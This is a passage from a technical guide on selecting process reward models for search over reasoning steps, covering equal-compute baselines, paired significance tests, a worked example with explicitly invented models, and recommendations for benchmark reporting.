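The 0.9 level is the share of scores on complete programs that were not reversed, so it isn't a target for ProcessBench scores. The reversals were also independent of each other and as large as possible. A PRM's errors are often smaller, which would make them less harmful to a search, but they may also recur on similar steps, which would make them more harmful.

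### One strong PRM on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selection methods with a fixed PRM. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has a high ProcessBench score, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model. The p-values compare each method with best-of-8 across the 23 problem sets.

| Method | Mean accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7 | |
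| Beam search, four paths | 71.9 | 0.19 |
| One path, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 0.04 |
| Majority voting over 8 solutions | 71.4 | 0.01 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 0.99 |
| One path, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 0.04 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | below 0.001 |

The mean for MCTS is 1.5 points below best-of-8, which seems inconsistent with its p-value. The test ranks the differences by size, so a few problem sets with large losses can lower the mean without changing the test result much. Neither MCTS nor beam search differs significantly from best-of-8, but that doesn't prove they are equally accurate.

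Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished path in the tree and stops at the first complete solution. It is the only method in the table that had a large loss, although it used the same PRM and policy model as the others. Keeping one path and choosing from 20 candidates instead of 6 didn't help either, as one would expect if the PRM's errors do more harm in wider searches.

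Perfect selection among the eight sampled solutions would have scored 79.8%. Best-of-8 scored only 1.3 points higher than majority voting, which left plenty of room for better selection.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the result to unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This would help explain why MCTS, which here used only the scores of complete solutions, had the best average rank of the tree searches.

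Some of that decline would occur even with a perfect PRM, because early in a solution the outcome still depends on steps that the policy model hasn't written. Steps far from the end also occur only in long solutions, which tend to belong to harder problems. The decline therefore shows that early scores are weaker guides, but it doesn't show how much a better PRM could improve them.

One pair of models is enough to show that a high ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee a gain from search. But this policy model is strong at mathematics, and search might help a weaker policy model more, as it did in the experiment with six PRMs.

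## How to choose a reward model for a search system

Running a full search with every available PRM would take too long, so it makes sense to start with quick tests and run the slower ones on only a few candidates.

1. Use benchmark scores to discard the clearly weak PRMs, and keep three to five of the leaders. In the experiment with six PRMs, benchmark scores were better at picking out weak models than at ordering strong ones. It is worth keeping one PRM trained on value labels even if its score is low, because a benchmark of correctness labels can underrate it. If only a point or two separates the last PRM kept from the first one dropped, the cut is in the wrong place.

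2. Run the sibling-ranking check with the policy model that the system will use. It comes before the pilot because it needs no search. If a second batch of completions agrees with the first only slightly more than half the time, the sibling steps are too similar to rank and the check needs different problems.

3. Run a pilot on a few hundred held-out problems, meaning problems that nobody used to tune the system. Use the intended search, aggregation rule and budget, since the sibling check covers none of these. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend testing a reward model inside the search algorithm it will guide. Record whether any surviving path reached the right answer, as well as whether the search returned it. If right answers often survive but the search returns something else, the rule for picking the final answer is at fault. If they rarely survive, either the PRM prunes badly or the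 policy model seldom finds them.

4. Run majority voting and best-of-N on the same problems with the same amount of compute, including the PRM's share. Search is worth building only if it beats both. A common mistake is to match the number of solutions instead, which hides the cost of the PRM.

5. Repeat the pilot with about four times the budget, because over-optimisation may appear only in wider searches. The warning sign is that the PRM's scores for the returned answers keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls. Each budget needs its own figure. An average over several values of N, such as the one in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* for N from 8 to 128, can't show a decline.

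6. Compare the finalists on the same fresh problems with a paired test. The winner of the pilot may have been lucky, and fresh problems remove that advantage. If its lead mostly disappears, the cheaper PRM is the better choice.

### Comparing methods at equal compute

A language model performs roughly 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations to process a text. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses this approximation to calculate the combined compute of the policy model and the reward model. If both have the same number of parameters, you can compare their compute by counting only tokens, including those the reward model reads.

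Suppose a search samples 16 candidate steps of 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and the policy model and reward model each have 7 billion parameters. The policy model writes 8,000 tokens, the length of 16 complete solutions. The table shows how many solutions majority voting could sample with the same compute as the whole search. The table ignores the problem statement, which is short.

| Reward model | Tokens it reads | Tokens it writes | Equal-compute majority voting |
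|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar PRM, reads only the new step | 8,000 | almost none | 32 solutions |
| Scalar PRM, rereads the whole partial solution | 44,000 | almost none | 104 solutions |
| Generative PRM, reads only the new step | 8,000 | 144,000 | 320 solutions |

A scalar PRM returns a number, while a generative PRM generates a critique first. The table assumes 900 tokens per critique, which is about what Liu and colleagues list for one generative reward model on RewardBench, compared with one token for a scalar model. The first and third rows also assume that the software stores the PRM's earlier computation. Otherwise, the PRM reprocesses every partial solution from the start, and its computation grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. A scalar PRM with 72 billion parameters would raise the 32 solutions in the first row to about 180.

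Published comparisons of how long generative and scalar reward models take vary widely. In the survey's figures, one generative model took about five times as long as a scalar one (92.5 seconds against 18.7 per thousand samples). Another took more than 10 seconds per task, against less than 0.1 for the scalar model. A search cannot start its next round until it has the scores, so ten rounds at more than 10 seconds each would add more than 100 seconds to every answer, even if all the calls in a round ran in parallel.

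Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write critiques of complete solutions and used the average verdict in best-of-N. Their cost formula is:

C = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of critiques per solution, and λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. With λ = 2 and V = 32, generating and critiquing one solution takes as much compute as generating 65 solutions without critiques.

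Best-of-N with critiques matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much compute to do so. It needed 128 times as much compute to gain 3.8%, which is only about five of the 128 MATH problems in the test. Critiques helped more on hard problems, where the relative improvement over voting reached 30%.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with a generative PRM that judges each step. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, majority voting worked better than the PRM with small token budgets but worse with large ones.

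A verifier that uses a lot of compute can still reduce the total if the system stops early. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier scores two answers first, and the policy model writes more answers only if the verifier rejects both. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, this method reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used. A developer who plans to stop early should measure average tokens per problem instead of assuming that every problem uses the maximum.

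Counting the tokens a verifier reads can also change the equal-compute baseline considerably. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628, while producing one solution meant writing 5,284 and reading 795. The baseline is 8 votes if only written tokens count, and 19 if both do. Readers need to know which tokens the researchers counted to judge a claim of equal compute.

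### How many problems the final comparison needs

Two PRMs disagree on a problem if search gets the right answer with one and not the other. Only these problems help show which PRM is better. McNemar's paired test counts how many of them search solves with each PRM, then calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven.

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, the number of problems needed is about:

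n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) ÷ d²

Here q is the share of problems on which the PRMs disagree, and d is the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of problems and their accuracy differs by 2 percentage points, then n = 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.0004) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,950 problems.

| Share of disagreements | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 4-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
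| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |
| 33% | 26,000 | 6,500 | 1,600 |

MATH500 is too small for most of these comparisons. If two reward models lead to different outcomes, one correct and one wrong, on 10% of its 500 problems, and the true difference in accuracy is 2 points, the expected split is 30 wins to 20. Fifty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The chance of detecting the difference is only 29%, and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 3.9 points.

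Comparing the two overall accuracies without pairing would take about 6,300 problems at an accuracy near 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that pairing reduces the variance using results the researchers already have. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general. Developers who don't want to write the analysis themselves can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that runs paired tests and corrects for multiple comparisons. In a public comparison of several models, its paper finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks aren't significant after correction.

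The 10% figure may be too low, because the policy model samples its steps at random. Miller gives an example in which the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs of the same search with the same PRM would then disagree on a third of the problems. The developer can estimate the real share from the pilot, then read the required number of problems from the table.

### Cheaper comparisons

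Repeating each search reduces the noise from sampling. In Miller's example, a second run cuts the variance of a single model's accuracy by a third, and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of problems. The reduction can be larger when comparing two PRMs, if the same problems are hard for both. If their success rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.9 and difficulty is spread as in Miller's example, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 6,900 problems with one run each, but under 2,000 with four.

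Four runs on each of 2,000 problems take 8,000 searches, while one run on each of 6,900 problems takes 6,900. Repetition therefore requires fewer problems but more searches, which helps when problems with known answers are scarce. The analysis should average the runs for each problem first, because four answers to the same problem aren't independent. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so changes the system being tested and, in a search, would make the candidates more alike.

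Choosing problems of medium difficulty saves compute. Suppose 70% of the problems are ones the policy model always or never solves, whichever PRM guides it. All the disagreements then fall in the other 30%, so testing only on those raises a 10% disagreement rate to 33% and a 2-point difference to 6.7 points. About 580 of these problems are enough, instead of 1,950 unselected ones. Finding them means sampling several ordinary solutions to each of about 1,950 problems, which takes far less compute than searching on them all. The developer should choose them by the policy model's success rate without a PRM, so that the selection favours neither finalist. A small sample of easy problems is also worth including, because Snell and colleagues found that wider beam searches lost accuracy on them.

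Testing can also stop early for a PRM that is clearly losing. But repeatedly checking the results at the 5% level raises the risk of a false alarm, to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks. A simple safeguard is to require a p-value below 0.001 at every check before the last. After 50 disagreements, a PRM would then be dropped only if it had won 13 or fewer.

### A worked shortlist

This example compares three invented PRMs with 7 billion parameters each. Alder and Birch are scalar, and Cedar is generative. The search is the same as in the cost example, with 16 candidates per round, of which it keeps two. Best-of-16 uses as much compute as the search because it writes and scores the same number of steps. The pilot has 400 problems.

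| PRM | Benchmark score | Sibling agreement | Search accuracy | Best-of-16 | Majority voting at equal compute | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 71 | 57% | 57.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 16,000 |
| Birch | 64 | 70% | 64.5 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 16,000 |
| Cedar | 78 | 72% | 66.0 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 160,000 |

Alder has a higher benchmark score than Birch, but search with Alder does worse than majority voting. Search with Birch does better on 45 of the 60 problems where the two models lead to different results (p ≈ 0.0001), so the developer can drop Alder without further tests.

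Cedar leads Birch by 1.5 points, or six problems, which could easily be chance, and it uses ten times as much compute. The developer therefore gives Birch the same compute by sampling 160 candidates per round instead of 16, and accuracy falls two points, to 62.5%. That drop could also be chance, but there is no sign that a wider search with Birch would match Cedar's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest a cascade for cases like this, in which a model that uses little compute filters the candidates and one that uses more evaluates only those that remain. Here, Birch scores all 16 candidates and Cedar writes critiques of the best four. This takes 54,000 tokens per problem, a third of what Cedar uses alone.

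The remaining candidates are Birch alone and the cascade. Their results differ on 195 of 1,950 fresh problems, of which the cascade gets 117 right and Birch 78. The cascade's 2-point advantage is significant (p < 0.01), but it takes 3.4 times the compute. That is probably not worthwhile for a system that answers simple questions at high volume, but it may well be for one that handles a few difficult problems a day.

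### What benchmark papers should report

A developer could skip some of this work if benchmark papers showed how well their scores predict results in use. Several recent papers make such claims, but only for reward models that score complete responses, either in best-of-N or as a reward for training. Although none of these papers tests search over reasoning steps, the same standards apply to their claims.

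The strength of the evidence that a benchmark predicts search performance depends most on how many reward models were compared. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a search agent with each of two reward models. The reward model with the higher benchmark score produced the better agent, which they say supports the benchmark's "predictive validity". But a benchmark with no predictive value would rank two models correctly half the time.

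*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, and emphasizes that both are higher than those of two other benchmarks. All its Spearman values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it compared six models without ties. With only six models, the 95% interval for the 0.37 correlation would run from −0.63 to 0.91, so the ranking of the three benchmarks would mean very little.

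The strongest evidence comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They compared 20 reward models in best-of-16 and reported a separate correlation for each policy model. They also trained a policy model with each of 17 reward models. Benchmark scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the training results, while scores on an older benchmark accounted for less than 10%. At exactly 60%, the Pearson correlation would be 0.77, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.91.

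The best reward model can change with the policy model, so separate results for each policy model are important. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, used four policy models but averaged their results before calculating a correlation, so the correlation can't show whether the ranking held for each one. It also measured the quality of the chosen responses by their textual similarity to reference answers, which the paper acknowledges is only a rough proxy.

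The spread of the accuracy scores also matters, because a narrow range lowers the correlation of even a good measure. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of reward models' verdicts had a Pearson correlation of only 0.37 with results after training on one benchmark, but the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%. A score that also takes the models' stated reasons into account reached 0.95. The comparison included the paper's own models, whose training targeted sound reasons, so an independent set of models would be a fairer test.

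To support a claim that a step-level benchmark predicts search accuracy, its authors should report:

- The number of reward models, ideally 20 or more. An observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.98 with six models and 0.55 to 0.92 with 20.
- Results for at least three policy models from different families, each with its own correlation and interval.
- The correlation among the leading models alone, since a few weak ones can produce most of the agreement.
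- The selection loss for each policy model, next to the accuracy of an average reward model and of majority voting at equal compute.
- The result for every problem, so that others can run paired tests.
- The tokens and time that each reward model used. Liu and colleagues also ask for throughput and memory use.

With invented numbers, such a report might read: "Across 20 PRMs, the Spearman correlation with beam search accuracy was 0.72 (0.41 to 0.88) for the first policy model. Among the top eight, it was 0.20 (−0.59 to 0.79), and choosing the benchmark leader lost 1.8 points." From this, a developer would know to shortlist models by benchmark score and then run a pilot on the leaders.
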